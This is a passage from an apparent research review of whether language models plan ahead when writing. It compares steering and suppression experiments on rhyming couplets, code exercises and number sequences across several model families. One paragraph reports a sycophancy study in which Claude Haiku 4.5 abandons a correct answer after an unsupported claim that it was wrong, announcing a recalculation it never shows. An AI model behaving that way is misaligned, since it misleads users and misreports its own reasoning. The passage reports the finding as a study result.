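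It also guessed "walk" in five of the six responses that ended in "drive". That would fit an early preference that reasoning occasionally overturns, but the evidence is only six responses to one question. In the ordinary cases, the text never departed from the model's preference, so the persistence of a wrong answer in those cases doesn't show that it would survive such a departure.

Other studies measure when a model settles on an answer, and the timing varies widely. In *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), a model answered multiple-choice questions about images, and in 33.8% of its reasoning errors the wrong option led by the halfway point and kept its lead. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), answers to arithmetic problems mostly settled near the end of the reasoning, and a model could lose a correct answer it could give at the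 start. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) reports that strong early leads can reverse.

All three define a model's commitment as the point after which its answer never changes. A commitment in this sense can't be reversed, because any reversal would move the commitment to a later point. An early commitment is therefore no evidence that the model's answer would have been hard to change.

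### Stable plans and stuck ones

A model that keeps its target after a stray word could be planning well or could be unable to adjust. The philosopher Michael Bratman offers a way to tell these apart in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*. He argues that it is rational for people's intentions to resist reconsideration, because people have limited time and attention and need to coordinate, as long as a good enough reason can still overcome that resistance. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, summarises the requirement as being "appropriately resistant to change".

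Bratman emphasises that people often keep a plan out of habit, without deliberating. A language model could therefore show this kind of stability without explicitly weighing its options, as long as it keeps and drops targets in the right cases.

For the carrot couplet, this requires two stray words that are equally surprising, only one of which gives the model a good reason to change its planned ending. If the line begins "His hunger roared", "rabbit" is still a good ending, and a stable plan should persist. If it begins "His rabbit", ending on the same word would be clumsy, and the model should switch to "habit". The model is stuck if it ends on "rabbit" in both cases, and it had no stable plan if it drops "rabbit" in both.

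Philosophers have applied Bratman's account to artificial agents, but those agents have a dedicated component for intentions, which an ordinary language model lacks. *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* proposes that an agent should reconsider its intention when an incompatible option looks valuable enough on some measure that takes almost no effort to check. In the couplet, such a measure might be how well "habit" fits the words so far, which the model could compute while predicting the next token.

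Models fall well short of this standard when they defend or give up whole answers in conversation. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that models became more confident in an answer, and more likely to keep it, merely because they could see that they had given it. The same models gave too much weight to advice that opposed their answers. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example in which Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly judged that a number was smaller than 93.5. The model kept this answer when it was simply asked to state its final answer. When the request began with a claim that the answer was probably wrong, the model announced a recalculation, showed none, and switched to the wrong answer. An unsupported claim is a poor reason to change, so the first answer was neither irrevocable nor stable in Bratman's sense.

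In 1890 the psychologist William James proposed a different test, which is whether something pursues a fixed end by varying its means. Iron filings drawn to a magnet press forever against a card placed in the way, while Romeo climbs or goes around a wall between him and Juliet. James took this as the mark of a mind, but one can use it as a test for planning without accepting that conclusion.

A model passes the test if, after a sampled token departs from its plan, it reaches the same target by a new route, as in "His hunger vanished like a startled rabbit". It fails if it continues along the old route and writes "His hunger vanished a starving rabbit". The experimenter must also confirm that "rabbit" was already the target before the departure, to rule out improvisation.

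James's test requires an obstacle in the text and a target that nobody has manipulated, so the steering experiments on Haiku don't meet its conditions. The test also doesn't assess whether the target is still worth reaching, so a model that began "His rabbit" and found a new way to reach "rabbit" would pass it but fail Bratman's test.

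## The view that the target is recomputed or revised at every token

If a model writes "His hunger vanished like a startled rabbit", it may have kept "rabbit" as its target after the stray word, or it may have recomputed the ending from the text so far. In the second case, there was no long-standing plan for the stray word to disrupt.

This view comes in two versions. In the first, the model often has no stored target and looks back at the prompt to find an ending when one is due. In the second, the model has a target from the start, but the target drifts as the model generates more text.

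### Finding a plan by taking it away

The clearest case of a line written without a stored target comes from Gemma-2-2B. Nainani and colleagues searched the model for features that met two criteria.

The feature must encode a future token. The researchers checked this by comparing the vector that a feature adds to the activations with the vector for each token in the vocabulary. A feature passed if its closest matches included a token that the model later wrote.

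The feature must also pass the suppression test described earlier, meaning that removing it at an early position changes the words that follow and the model no longer produces the future token.

A 100-token prompt gives more than 40 million combinations of feature, layer and position, too many to test one by one. The researchers therefore kept the 20,000 to 30,000 that best explained the model's next token and suppressed them in groups that pointed to the same future token.

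Claude 3.5 Haiku had represented "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break of the carrot couplet. Given the same couplet, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No group of features met both criteria at any point in the line. When the researchers examined the features behind "habit" by hand, they found one group that responded to speech sounds such as "et" and another that responded to compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". The features that favoured "habit" mattered only at the last word. The researchers' working hypothesis is that cues of sound and theme combined there to select the rhyme.

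The line reads like an improvised one. "Crunchy" suits a carrot but does nothing to prepare for "habit".

The search could still have missed a plan. It covered only features from the component that processes information within a single position, so it left out features of the information that attention moves between positions. It also looked for particular future tokens, whereas a model's target might be a rhyme sound that matches many words, but only loosely.

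The criteria also exclude plans that the model forms again after they are suppressed, which is a bigger problem for the question of replanning. Suppose the researchers suppress "rabbit" early in a line, and the model forms the same target again a word later, takes a different route and still ends on "rabbit". By William James's standard, this would be good evidence that the model was pursuing a fixed end. But because "rabbit" didn't disappear, it wouldn't qualify as planning under the criteria. Nainani and colleagues could therefore find only plans that the model abandoned when the plans were suppressed.

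### Planning and improvising in code

The researchers then used the Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a set of short Python exercises with tests that a correct program must pass. They took 60 exercises that instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B solved at temperature zero. Their method clearly labeled only 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. Some of the other cases were ambiguous because the future token already appeared in the prompt or because steering turned the output into nonsense.

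The model switched between planning and improvising across similar exercises, and even from one token to the next. The researchers found no clear rule for when it did each. An experimenter therefore has to check that a target exists at a given point before inserting a stray token there, even if the model planned elsewhere in the same program.

One exercise asks for the nth tetrahedral number, which is the number of balls in a triangular pyramid n layers high. The sequence runs 1, 4, 10, 20, 35. Gemma first handled the cases where n is 1 or less, then returned the standard formula,

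n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6.

Features for the later "2" were active just before the model wrote the opening bracket. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model called the function on n − 1 and added 1 to the result.

This is a new approach, and a sensible kind to try. Each tetrahedral number is the previous one plus the next layer of the pyramid, which has n(n + 1)/2 balls. But Gemma added 1 instead of the whole layer. Since its program gives 1 when n is 1, it returns n. For n = 5, it returns 5, but the test requires 35.

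The suppression may have made a good replacement unusually hard to find. The usual expression for the size of a layer also contains a "2", so suppressing that number interfered with both standard solutions. The model could have avoided the "2" by adding up the numbers from 1 to n, but this is a less obvious way to write the program.

Two other exercises had similar results. In both, the model wrote coherent code that solved an easier problem than the one it had been set. The first exercise was to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. With "sort" suppressed, the model wrote a program that returned the largest single digit, so it would give 3 instead of 321 for the digits 1, 2 and 3. The second was to sort pairs by their second item. With the "1" that identifies the second item suppressed, the model closed the bracket early and sorted the pairs by their first item.

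These failures don't show that replanning usually makes things worse. The researchers chose exercises that the model already solved, so a change of plan couldn't improve the result.

The base version of Gemma, before instruction tuning, wrote the wrong formula 1 + 2(n − 1) on the tetrahedral exercise. It had features for the correct "2" but also for a minus sign, and when the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula. As with "rabbit" and "habit" in Haiku, the model already represented the alternative, so it needed little new computation.

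The base model solved all 11 exercises on which the tuned model improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned model planned. Planning may be easier to get wrong, or the exercises that call for it may be harder.

For the tetrahedral case, the paper's main text lists the suppressed token as "2", but the appendix lists it as "1". The main text is probably right, because "1" appears in the prompt and twice in the new expression, so the example wouldn't meet the researchers' criteria if they had suppressed "1".

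The claimed starting point of the plan is harder to accept. The researchers trace it to the word "find" in the instruction "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". Later tokens can't affect the model's state at "find", so that state contains nothing about tetrahedral numbers. Another of their exercises, about tuples with divisible elements, starts with the same words up to "find", so the model's state there must be the same in both.

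A feature at "find" can't be a plan for this formula, though it could make a "2" more likely in general, and suppressing it could still alter the program. The model may well have formed a plan for the formula at a later position, closer to where it wrote it.

### Where larger models find the rhyme

Gemma-2-2B is small, so its improvised couplet might be weak evidence about larger models. Ma and Rui studied 14 models from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the rhyme information at the line break.

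To find the information, they trained simple classifiers on 1,000 couplets to predict the second line's rhyme word from the activations at one position, then tested them on 200 other couplets. In the largest model of each family, the classifiers predicted the rhyme better from the line break than from the first position of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

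The classifiers were picking up more than general hints about what comes next. On ordinary text, the same method did no better eight tokens ahead than guessing from word frequencies. It did much better on the couplets, where the rhyme word came about eight tokens after the line break on average.

However, the line break attends to the rhyme word, so some information about the rhyme may collect at the line break as a side effect. Ma and Rui replaced the state in all layers at once with the state from a different rhyme. Doing this at the line break redirected 67% of rhymes in Gemma-3-27B and at most 7% in any other model. Doing it at the rhyme word redirected 76% in Qwen3-32B and 75% in Llama-3.1-70B.

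A swap at the rhyme word is weak evidence of a plan, though. In the earliest layers, the state at a word contains little besides the word itself, so replacing it is much like editing the prompt. In one published example, Ma and Rui replaced "dark" with "night" at the first layer, and the model ended the next line with "light". A model could rhyme with the substituted word whether or not it planned ahead.

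The swaps within the second line are more revealing, because none of them changed the rhyme in any model. If a model had formed its target at the first word of the line and used it from then on, a swap there should have changed the rhyme. Later positions apparently drew on the end of the first line instead. Ma and Rui tested only a few positions, so a target could still have formed nearer the end of the second line.

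In Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, the position that controls the rhyme shifts from the rhyme word to the line break around the thirtieth layer. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads that copy information from the rhyme word to the line break. Replacing only the information these heads copied redirected 57% of rhymes, nearly as many as replacing the whole state at the best single layer (63%).

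Even Gemma-3-27B doesn't depend on the line break alone. Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the rhyme word, the line break, or both, and the model still rhymed well unless they blocked both. So if something disturbed the stored target, the model could fall back on the rhyme word.

Ma and Rui also raise the possibility that the state at the line break affects the rhyme only when a researcher replaces it, and that the model doesn't normally use it. If so, Gemma-3-27B would be more like the other models than it appears.

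### How rereading can imitate a kept plan

A model that attends to the prompt again at each token can recover from a stray word without having kept a plan. Suppose it has no target word when the sampler begins its second line with "His hunger vanished". Near the end of that line, the model attends to "grab it" in the first line and favors a word that rhymes and fits the context. The text mentions a carrot and hunger, so "rabbit" is an obvious choice.

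The model has now written the same ending that it would have written without the stray word, because the prompt was still there. No target survived the departure, since none existed before it, though the result looks like persistence to an observer.

Some open models seem to work this way. The Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen studied attend back to the end of the first line near the end of the second and retrieve the rhyme. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line from every token of the second. These heads contribute much to the prediction only at certain positions, usually late in the line. A stray word in the middle of the line would come before most of this influence, so it would do little harm as long as the model had room left to finish.

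Rereading therefore makes the rhyme robust, but it doesn't help the model prepare for it. In one of Ma and Rui's examples, the prompt included the opening words "The children laughed in bliss, until they all". After they swapped in the state for "joy", the model finished the line with "became a toy". The line rhymes but makes little sense, and the model had no chance to choose opening words that led up to "toy". Many stray words would likewise leave a model to reach its rhyme from an opening that doesn't prepare for it.

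The carrot couplet is a particularly poor test of whether a model kept its target, because the text alone points so strongly to "rabbit".

A better test would use a first line that leaves several endings for the second about equally likely. If the first line ends in "tight", the second could end in "night", "light" or "sight". By rereading the first line, the model could recover the rhyme sound but not the word it had favoured at the line break. An experimenter could identify that word, insert a stray word into the second line, and check whether the model still ended on its original choice more often than chance.

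This test may not suit every model. When Maar and colleagues steered two models between "night" and "light" after a line ending in "tight", they changed a word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. Steering between rhyme sounds worked better. Models of this size may mostly store the sound and select the word later. If so, they would have no particular word to keep.

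A more direct approach would be to change the prompt's stored state after the departure. Asvin G. and Lindsey did something similar by overwriting a stored prompt with one about haggis. In the couplet, an experimenter could replace the stored keys and values for "grab it" with those for a phrase with a different rhyme after the stray word appeared. If the ending followed the new rhyme, the model was rereading. If it still rhymed with "grab it", the model must have stored the rhyme elsewhere, such as at the line break.

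Ma and Rui's swaps at the rhyme word don't settle this, because the swaps came before the model had processed the line break. The new rhyme could therefore spread to any position that normally stores a target.

A model also can't recover a choice by rereading if the text contains no clues to it. When a prompt asks a model to think of a food and describe it without naming it, the prompt doesn't reveal which food the model chose. If a stray word interrupted the description and the model continued to describe the same food, it could have inferred the food from its earlier sentences. But if the stray word came before any useful clue, the model would need to have stored its choice internally to continue with the same food.

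### Targets that drift

On the other version of this view, the model has a target from the start, but the target changes as the model writes. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) develops a mathematical account of how this could happen.

They start from the idea that a model trained to predict the next token implicitly considers whole responses. If I is the prompt, s a possible response and x the next token, then

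P(x | I) = ∫ P(x | s) P(s | I) ds.

In words, the model weighs every response it might give by how well it suits the prompt, then averages what those responses would have as their next token. By Bayes' rule, the weight of each response depends on two things:

P(s | I, φ) ∝ P(I | s, φ) · P(s | φ).

Here φ is the type of task. P(s | φ), the *prior*, is the probability the model assigns to a response for tasks of that type before accounting for the details of the prompt. P(I | s, φ), the *likelihood*, is how well the response would explain this particular prompt.

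Yan and colleagues argue that human text is slightly unfamiliar to a model, because the language a model produces differs from the human text it learned from. A human prompt is therefore weak evidence of which response is called for, and the prior dominates at first. As the model adds its own, more familiar text, the likelihood sharpens, and the target moves from the model's usual output to what the prompt calls for, then settles.

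If this view is right, a target can change even when the sampled tokens haven't departed from the plan. This would also explain why a model's early activations predict its later words poorly, since the model may have replaced the target they encode by then.

The account doesn't directly address stray words, but it implies that they should change the target more easily early in a text than late. A commitment that was irrevocable from the start would show no such difference. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model gives "rabbit" a probability of 80% and "habit" 20%, and the sampler then draws a word that is ten times likelier in lines that end in "habit" than in lines that end in "rabbit". The weights become 0.8 × 1 and 0.2 × 10, so "habit" rises to about 71%. If the line so far had already made the model 99% sure of "rabbit", the same word would raise "habit" to only about 9%.

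However, if a model follows Bayes' rule exactly and samples each token from its own probabilities, its text can't be expected to move its target in any particular direction. The model's own words give it no new information about the prompt. A sampled word may make "rabbit" more or less likely, but averaged over all the words the model might have sampled, the probability of "rabbit" stays at 80%.

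Bayes' rule can explain why a model becomes more confident in one response as it writes, but not why it should move steadily from a biased response to a correct one. That shift requires something else, such as the model treating its own text as better evidence than it is. Yan and colleagues assume that models handle their own text differently from human text, and most of their explanation depends on that assumption.

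### Guessing heights

Yan and colleagues tested the account on two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In the first experiment, they asked each model to guess the heights of random people in the UK, one after another. They gave the model a different starting height between 151 and 220 centimetres each time and collected 69 sequences of 60 heights per model.

They then used regression to predict later heights from the model's activations. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the heights that the regression accounts for. R² fell sharply as they predicted further ahead. But when they always predicted eight tokens ahead, which in this format is the third height to come, R² rose over the course of the sequence, reaching nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1 for Qwen by the end. They interpret this as the models' plans shifting at first, then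 settling.

Their method can't support so strong a conclusion. Each regression along the sequence had only 69 cases, one per sequence, but 3,584 inputs for Qwen or 4,096 for Llama. With so many inputs, an ordinary regression can fit 69 numbers perfectly even if they are random. The researchers used LASSO, a version that penalises large weights and sets most weights to zero. This limits the problem, but they report no test on sequences left out of the regression, which would be needed to show by how much. The R² values measure how well each regression fits the data used to build it. Ma and Rui, by contrast, tested their classifiers on couplets left out of training.

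Repetition might explain why R² rose. The researchers asked for independent guesses so that one height wouldn't predict the next, but they ran the models at temperature zero, so the starting height determined the rest of the sequence. Models that always choose the most likely token often fall into loops. If a model ended up repeating "175, 168, 182", its activations would predict the third height ahead almost perfectly, with no more planning than it takes to count 0, 2, 4, 6. Overfitting alone doesn't easily explain the rise, because the regressions had the same number of cases and inputs throughout.

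One could check this by predicting each height from the last few heights in the text. If this worked as well as predicting from the activations, the high R² would not be evidence of a plan.

The evidence is also correlational. Yan and colleagues didn't change any activations, so they can't show that the activations that predicted a height helped produce it. A rising R² also doesn't show that a target moved. Early activations might predict later heights poorly because the model changed its plan, or because it didn't have one yet. Telling these apart would require following the prediction for a single future height through a sequence to see whether it changed before the model wrote that height.

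### Continuing a list of random numbers

The second experiment had a known correct answer. The researchers drew 64 numbers from a bell curve with a spread of 10 and asked the model to continue the list with 64 more. They then gave it only its own 64 numbers and asked for another 64. They did this 100 times for each of seven true averages, from −50 to 50.

According to their account, the first number after the human-supplied list should be biased, and later numbers should move towards the true average. The first number after the model's own list should be less biased. They report that both models started with a bias, usually towards negative numbers, and then corrected it.

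The comparison between the two kinds of list gives mixed results. These are Llama's average first numbers:

| True average | After the supplied list | After Llama's own list |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.70 | 49.24 |
| 30 | 29.41 | 33.68 |
| 10 | −1.91 | 9.39 |
| 0 | −9.63 | −2.71 |
| −10 | −14.53 | −14.28 |
| −30 | −31.84 | −34.29 |
| −50 | −47.67 | −49.84 |

When the true average was 10, Llama's first number improved from almost 12 away to less than 1 away. But at 30 and −30, it was further from the true average after Llama's own list than after the other list. Five of the seven differences between the two lists were statistically significant, and in two of those five the bias got worse.

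For Qwen, none of the seven differences was significant. Yan and colleagues point out that after Qwen's own list, fewer of its first numbers differed significantly from the true average. But those numbers varied more in every condition, which makes a real bias harder to detect. Qwen moved closer to the true average in six of the seven conditions, though always by less than 2.

The pattern of bias doesn't fit a simple prior very well either. The researchers describe the models as starting out biased towards about −30. If that bias came from a bell-shaped prior, it should be strongest when the true average is furthest away, at 50. In Llama it was strongest at 10 and almost absent at 30. The two largest biases, at 10 and 0, occurred where the list mixed positive and negative numbers, so the model may just have written minus signs too often.

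The later correction suggests that a poor first number doesn't have to throw off the rest of the sequence. But the poor number came from the model's own skewed predictions, so it may not have been unlikely under them. To learn what happens after an unlikely number, one could sample many such lists and examine those with an outlier, such as 35 when the true average is 0. If the next few numbers went back to the earlier average, the outlier would have left the target unchanged, whereas if they stayed high, a single unlikely sample would have moved it.

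## Whether the rewritten words lead to the new target

Gemma2 9B followed the line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" with "And stood for years, a testament to stick". When Maar and colleagues steered it towards words that rhyme with "core", one of its lines was "And stood for years, a testament to yore". This line ends on the new rhyme, but only the last word changed, and almost any noun could follow "a testament to".

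In another of their examples, the same model's words did lead to the new ending. After a first line about a bird's wing, it normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When it was steered towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where "bathed" and "golden" both lead to the last word.

Both steered lines would count as successes in a test that scores only endings, like the one behind the 70% figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two groups have tested whether the earlier words prepare for the ending on open models, with conflicting results. Maar and colleagues found that steered lines lead to their new rhymes about as well as ordinary lines lead to theirs, but Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that steered lines lead to their new rhymes.

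### Predicting the rhyme without the first line

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used 1,050 first lines, 105 for each of ten *rhyme families* (sets of words that rhyme with one another). In each family, they used 85 lines to build steering vectors, each based on the difference between a model's average activations for two families, and kept the other 20 for testing. They steered at whichever layer and position worked best, and each model wrote 50 second lines for every test line. In nearly all the models, steered lines ended with the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines ended with the original one.

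To find out whether the earlier words helped, the researchers devised a *regeneration test*. They deleted the first line, removed the last word of the second, and had the model finish what was left. In their example, "And stood for years, enduring every trick" becomes "And stood for years, enduring every". The model can no longer see "brick", so it has no rhyme to match. If it still tends to write "trick", or another word from the same family, the line itself must point to that ending. The score is a simple fraction:

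regeneration rate = lines whose new last word is in the intended rhyme family ÷ all lines tested.

For a steered line, the intended rhyme family is the new one. If steering had changed only the last word, removing that word would remove the steering's effect on the text, and the model would return to the new rhyme no more often than chance. Some rhyme sounds are common in any text, so the model would sometimes produce the new rhyme by chance. The researchers estimated this chance rate from how often words from the other families turned up.

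Every model scored above chance on ordinary lines. The rates for steered lines were close to those for ordinary lines, and in Gemma3 27B this also held for individual rhyme families. This is much broader evidence of backward planning than the Claude couplet, because it covers many models and thousands of lines.

However, a line can pass the test with very little preparation. One of the steered lines in the paper ends "heavy, day and night". The words "day and" are enough to predict "night". A model that started preparing two words before the end could score as well as one that built the whole line around its target.

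A model could even do well by improvising. If it wrote with no ending in mind and stopped at the first point where a rhyming word fit naturally, the earlier words in each line would predict its ending, but only because of where the model stopped.

The steering vector may carry meaning as well as sound. Many words that rhyme with "light" have related meanings, such as "bright" and "sight", so an average over lines that end in them could contain a general idea of light. That idea might lead the model to write "golden" even if the rhyme had no influence. Rhyme families such as "boat", "coat" and "throat" have less meaning in common, so the close match across families in Gemma3 27B suggests that shared meaning isn't the whole explanation, though it may contribute.

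### A new target for a half-written line

Maar and colleagues also measured how steering changed a model's predictions partway through a line. They gave the model lines it had written without steering, applied the steering at the end of the first line, and compared its next-token predictions with those it made without steering. The steered model therefore had a new target but was predicting from text written for the old one.

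In one case, the half-written line was "And stood for years, enduring". Gemma2 9B favoured "every trick" as the continuation without steering, and "sun and rain" when steered towards words that rhyme with "pain". The steered continuation is a sensible way to reach the new rhyme, even though the model had written the opening for a different one.

Of the results in these two papers on couplets, this one comes closest to replanning in the middle of a line, although the researchers supplied the new target.

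The researchers traced the change in Gemma2 9B to two attention heads, the ones that read the end of the first line from every token of the second. They ran the model without steering but gave these two heads the outputs they would have had with it. Then they compared the model's scores for two possible next tokens, the one that begins the steered continuation and the one that begins the original. For "sun" against "every", the difference was −2.6 without steering and 5.48 with it. Changing only the two heads brought it to 4.61, so they recovered

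(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) ≈ 89%

of the effect. Across four couplets, the figure ranged from 59% to 93%.

These percentages measure the effect on the next word, not on the rhyme at the end of the line, so they show that the two heads affect a word leading up to the rhyme. But the researchers picked positions near the middle of the line where steering already made a large difference, and four couplets are too few to establish how common this is. In one of the four, the heads recovered 66% of the effect, but the model still preferred the original continuation.

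The finding also suggests that a model can prepare for the end of a line without planning the whole line in advance. Each time Gemma2 9B generates a word, it can attend to the rhyme at the end of the first line and select a word that makes the rhyme easier to reach. In Gemma3 27B, regeneration rates were highest when the model could attend to both the rhyme word and the line break.

### A crossed test on Qwen-3

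Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They collected 985 first lines on 43 topics, all written by the larger Qwen-3 32B. The 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time.

The researchers steered individual features instead of using an average difference. These models represent a rhyme such as "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. They found such features with an automatic rule, which picked mostly relevant ones but missed a fair number. At the end of the first line, the researchers multiplied the old rhyme's features by −3, which pushes the model away from that sound, and another couplet's rhyme features by 7. In the larger models, the new line ended on the new rhyme about 40% of the time.

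To test whether the earlier words led to that rhyme, they removed the last word from the original and steered lines, then had the model complete each line with and without steering. The first line stayed in the prompt, unlike in the regeneration test.

| Line to complete | Steering on | Steering off |
|---|---|---|
| Original line | New rhyme about as often as after the steered line | Original rhyme in nearly 100% of cases |
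| Steered line | New rhyme about as often as after the original line | Original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases |

With steering on, there was no clear difference in how often the model reached the new rhyme after the steered lines and after the original lines. If the steered lines had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have reached it more often after them. With steering off, the model usually went back to the original rhyme, even after a line it had written while steered away from that rhyme.

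As Hanna and Ameisen point out, the drop from nearly 100% to nearly 60% is inflated because the test included only couplets in which the model originally rhymed. Completing one of those original lines mostly repeats that success, so a score near 100% is almost guaranteed. The drop is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the steered lines slightly favoured the new rhyme, or at least suited the old one less well.

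The 14B model's usual rhyming rate is also about 60%, so its result after a steered line may be normal. That comparison isn't quite fair either, since the selected first lines may be easier to rhyme. For a better comparison, the model would write second lines for the same couplets by random sampling, without steering, and then complete each line with its last word removed. The difference between this score and the score after steered lines would measure steering's effect on the line, separately from the effect of selecting the couplets.

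Steering changed the earlier words. Hanna and Ameisen counted how many tokens the original and steered lines shared before diverging, and compared this with lines sampled at temperature 1 without steering. In the 0.6B and 1.7B models, steering altered the line no more than ordinary sampling did. In the 8B and 14B models, steered lines diverged earlier than sampled ones, even when the steered model always took its most likely token.

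This measure shows that the target affects the middle of the line, but not whether the changed words lead toward the new rhyme. Steering could make a model change "enduring" to "surviving" without bringing the line any closer to that rhyme. The measure also doesn't show how much of the line changed, because two lines that differ in one early word and then agree again would count as diverging early.

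In the crossed test, the larger models differed slightly in the expected direction, reaching the new rhyme more often after steered lines and the old one less often. Hanna and Ameisen treat this as a possible beginning of backward planning, but they conclude in their abstract that even large models "seldom plan far ahead" in couplets.

### Planning for short phrases

In a minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features that favoured one particular word, such as "night", before the model would write it. These features often appeared when the rhyme needed a short phrase to set it up, as in "in the night". To test whether such features caused the model to write the set-up phrase, the researchers steered them on 100 openings from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The task involved no rhyme, so no earlier line could draw the model back to a different ending.

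The researchers checked whether each continuation contained the target word, whether the text made sense up to that word, and whether the model had adapted the preceding words to suit it. An AI model judged whether the text made sense, and the researchers checked a subset by hand for adaptation.

In one story, a girl went for a walk, saw a cat and "started to follow it". When the "night" feature was strengthened, she instead "saw a cat in the night". Steering towards "dream" sometimes produced "a recurring dream". This is better evidence than "in the night" that the model prepared for the target word, because few nouns commonly follow "recurring", while thousands can follow "in the".

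Larger models adapted the text more often, but even the 14B model met all three conditions in only about 10% of continuations. When the steering was too strong, the model sometimes wrote the target where it didn't fit, or wrote little besides the target. The experiment suggests that Qwen-3 can prepare for a word over a short distance, but rarely does so even under direct steering.

### Can both results be right?

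The most obvious explanation for the papers' conflicting results is that they test different things. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line, so only the words of the second line could indicate the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line visible, so when they turned steering off, the first line's rhyme word could lead the model back to the original sound. This effect would be strong in Qwen-3, since Ma and Rui found that models in this family rely on that word throughout.

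The methods certainly differ, which makes the 60% return to the original rhyme much weaker evidence against backward planning. A steered line might make its new rhyme only slightly more likely, while the visible first line made the old one much more likely. The model would then usually choose the old rhyme, even though the steered line had partly set up the new one.

But this explanation covers only the results with steering off. With steering on, both conditions had the same visible first line and the same steering towards the new rhyme, and differed only in the line to complete. If the steered lines contained useful preparation, some of its effect should have appeared in the results with steering on.

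Suppose, with invented numbers, that a steered line raises the chance of its new rhyme from 5% to 20% when the first line is removed, which multiplies the odds by 4.75. If it multiplied the odds by the same factor with the first line visible, the chance of the new rhyme would rise from 40% after the original line to 76% after the steered one. Hanna and Ameisen did not observe an increase like this.

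This conclusion may not hold if the 40% average combines two kinds of couplet. The steered features may have captured the new sound so well in some couplets that the model reached it after either line, and so poorly in the rest that neither line helped. Preparation would then make no visible difference in either group. Many of the steered lines also never reached the new rhyme when the model first wrote them, so there is little reason to expect their earlier words to lead to it, and including them may dilute any effect. Both explanations are conjecture, but comparing results couplet by couplet could test them.

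#### Model family

Some models appear in both papers. Maar and colleagues tested 23 models, including Qwen3 8B and 14B, and found that ordinary lines predict their own rhymes above chance in all of them. A complete lack of backward planning in Qwen3 therefore can't be the explanation, unless the regeneration test is measuring something else, such as a good choice of stopping point.

The strength of the effect may still depend on the model family. The instruction-tuned Gemma3 1B rhymed slightly better than the instruction-tuned Qwen3 8B, despite being an eighth of its size. Maar and colleagues found that models that rhymed better tended to have higher regeneration rates. A study of only Qwen3 models would be more likely to find weak preparation than one that included the larger Gemma models. The difference in rhyming ability between Gemma and Qwen may contribute to the disagreement, but this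 is an inference.

#### Choice of features

The two groups also changed different amounts of the model's internal state. One used an average difference, which includes everything that tends to distinguish lines with one rhyme from lines with another at a given layer. The other changed only the rhyme features it had selected with a rule, so the rest of the information about the old rhyme word stayed in the activations.

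When Ma and Rui replaced the entire state at the rhyme word, Qwen3 8B switched to the new rhyme in 53% of samples and Qwen3 14B in 63%. Hanna and Ameisen achieved about 40% in their larger models by steering selected features, which suggests that their steering missed part of what controls the rhyme. The comparison is rough because Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts and measured success by sampling.

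Steering with a few features can still work. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues steered with the difference between two features, one for each rhyme sound, and reached the new rhyme in 832 of 1,000 attempts on one prompt. They didn't report a regeneration rate for those lines, so the result shows only that features can control the ending.

#### Steering strength

Both groups tuned their steering to produce the new ending, not to make the words before it lead up to it well. Maar and colleagues used a fixed multiplier and searched for the best layer and position. Hanna and Ameisen found their multipliers of −3 and 7 by trial and error.

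Very strong steering could make a model choose the new rhyme regardless of the earlier words, which would hide any preparation in the crossed test. Strong steering forced words into unsuitable places in the stories, so this can happen, but it is unknown whether it happened in the couplets. Repeating the crossed test at several strengths would show whether steered lines begin to help when the steering is weaker.

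The most informative next experiment would be to run each group's test on the other's lines. If the steered Qwen-3 lines still predicted their new rhymes with the first line removed, the visible first line would explain much of the disagreement. Otherwise, the difference would have to come from the steering or the models. Running the crossed test on Gemma3 27B would show whether its regeneration rates stay high under a stricter comparison. Neither paper includes these experiments.

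### Choosing "a" or "an"

The two groups agree more closely when the preparation is only one word long. Hanna and Ameisen wrote 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", and checked whether the model's next word was the correct article. All the models were good at choosing "a", the more common answer, but the 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose it. Only the 14B model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time.

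The researchers then looked for features that represented the coming noun. Setting these features to zero in cases the model had got right made it less likely to choose "an". Multiplying them by five in cases it had got wrong made it much more likely to choose "an". Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", perhaps because the model chooses "a" by default. Changing random features instead never improved the model's choices.

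The "accountant" feature raises the score of "an" mostly through intermediate features, including some that promote "a" or "an" in general. When the researchers strengthened the "accountant" feature but held all the later features fixed, the effect became much weaker. This fits a model working backward from its noun to the right article better than the simpler explanation, that the feature raises the score of "an" directly, much as two words that often appear together might.

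Maar and colleagues studied the same choice by asking models questions that call for one noun, such as "elephant", and steering them towards another, such as "whale". All 23 models shifted from "an" towards "a" when the new noun required it. But when the question strongly suggested the original noun, steering produced the new noun much less often than a question written for the new noun would have.

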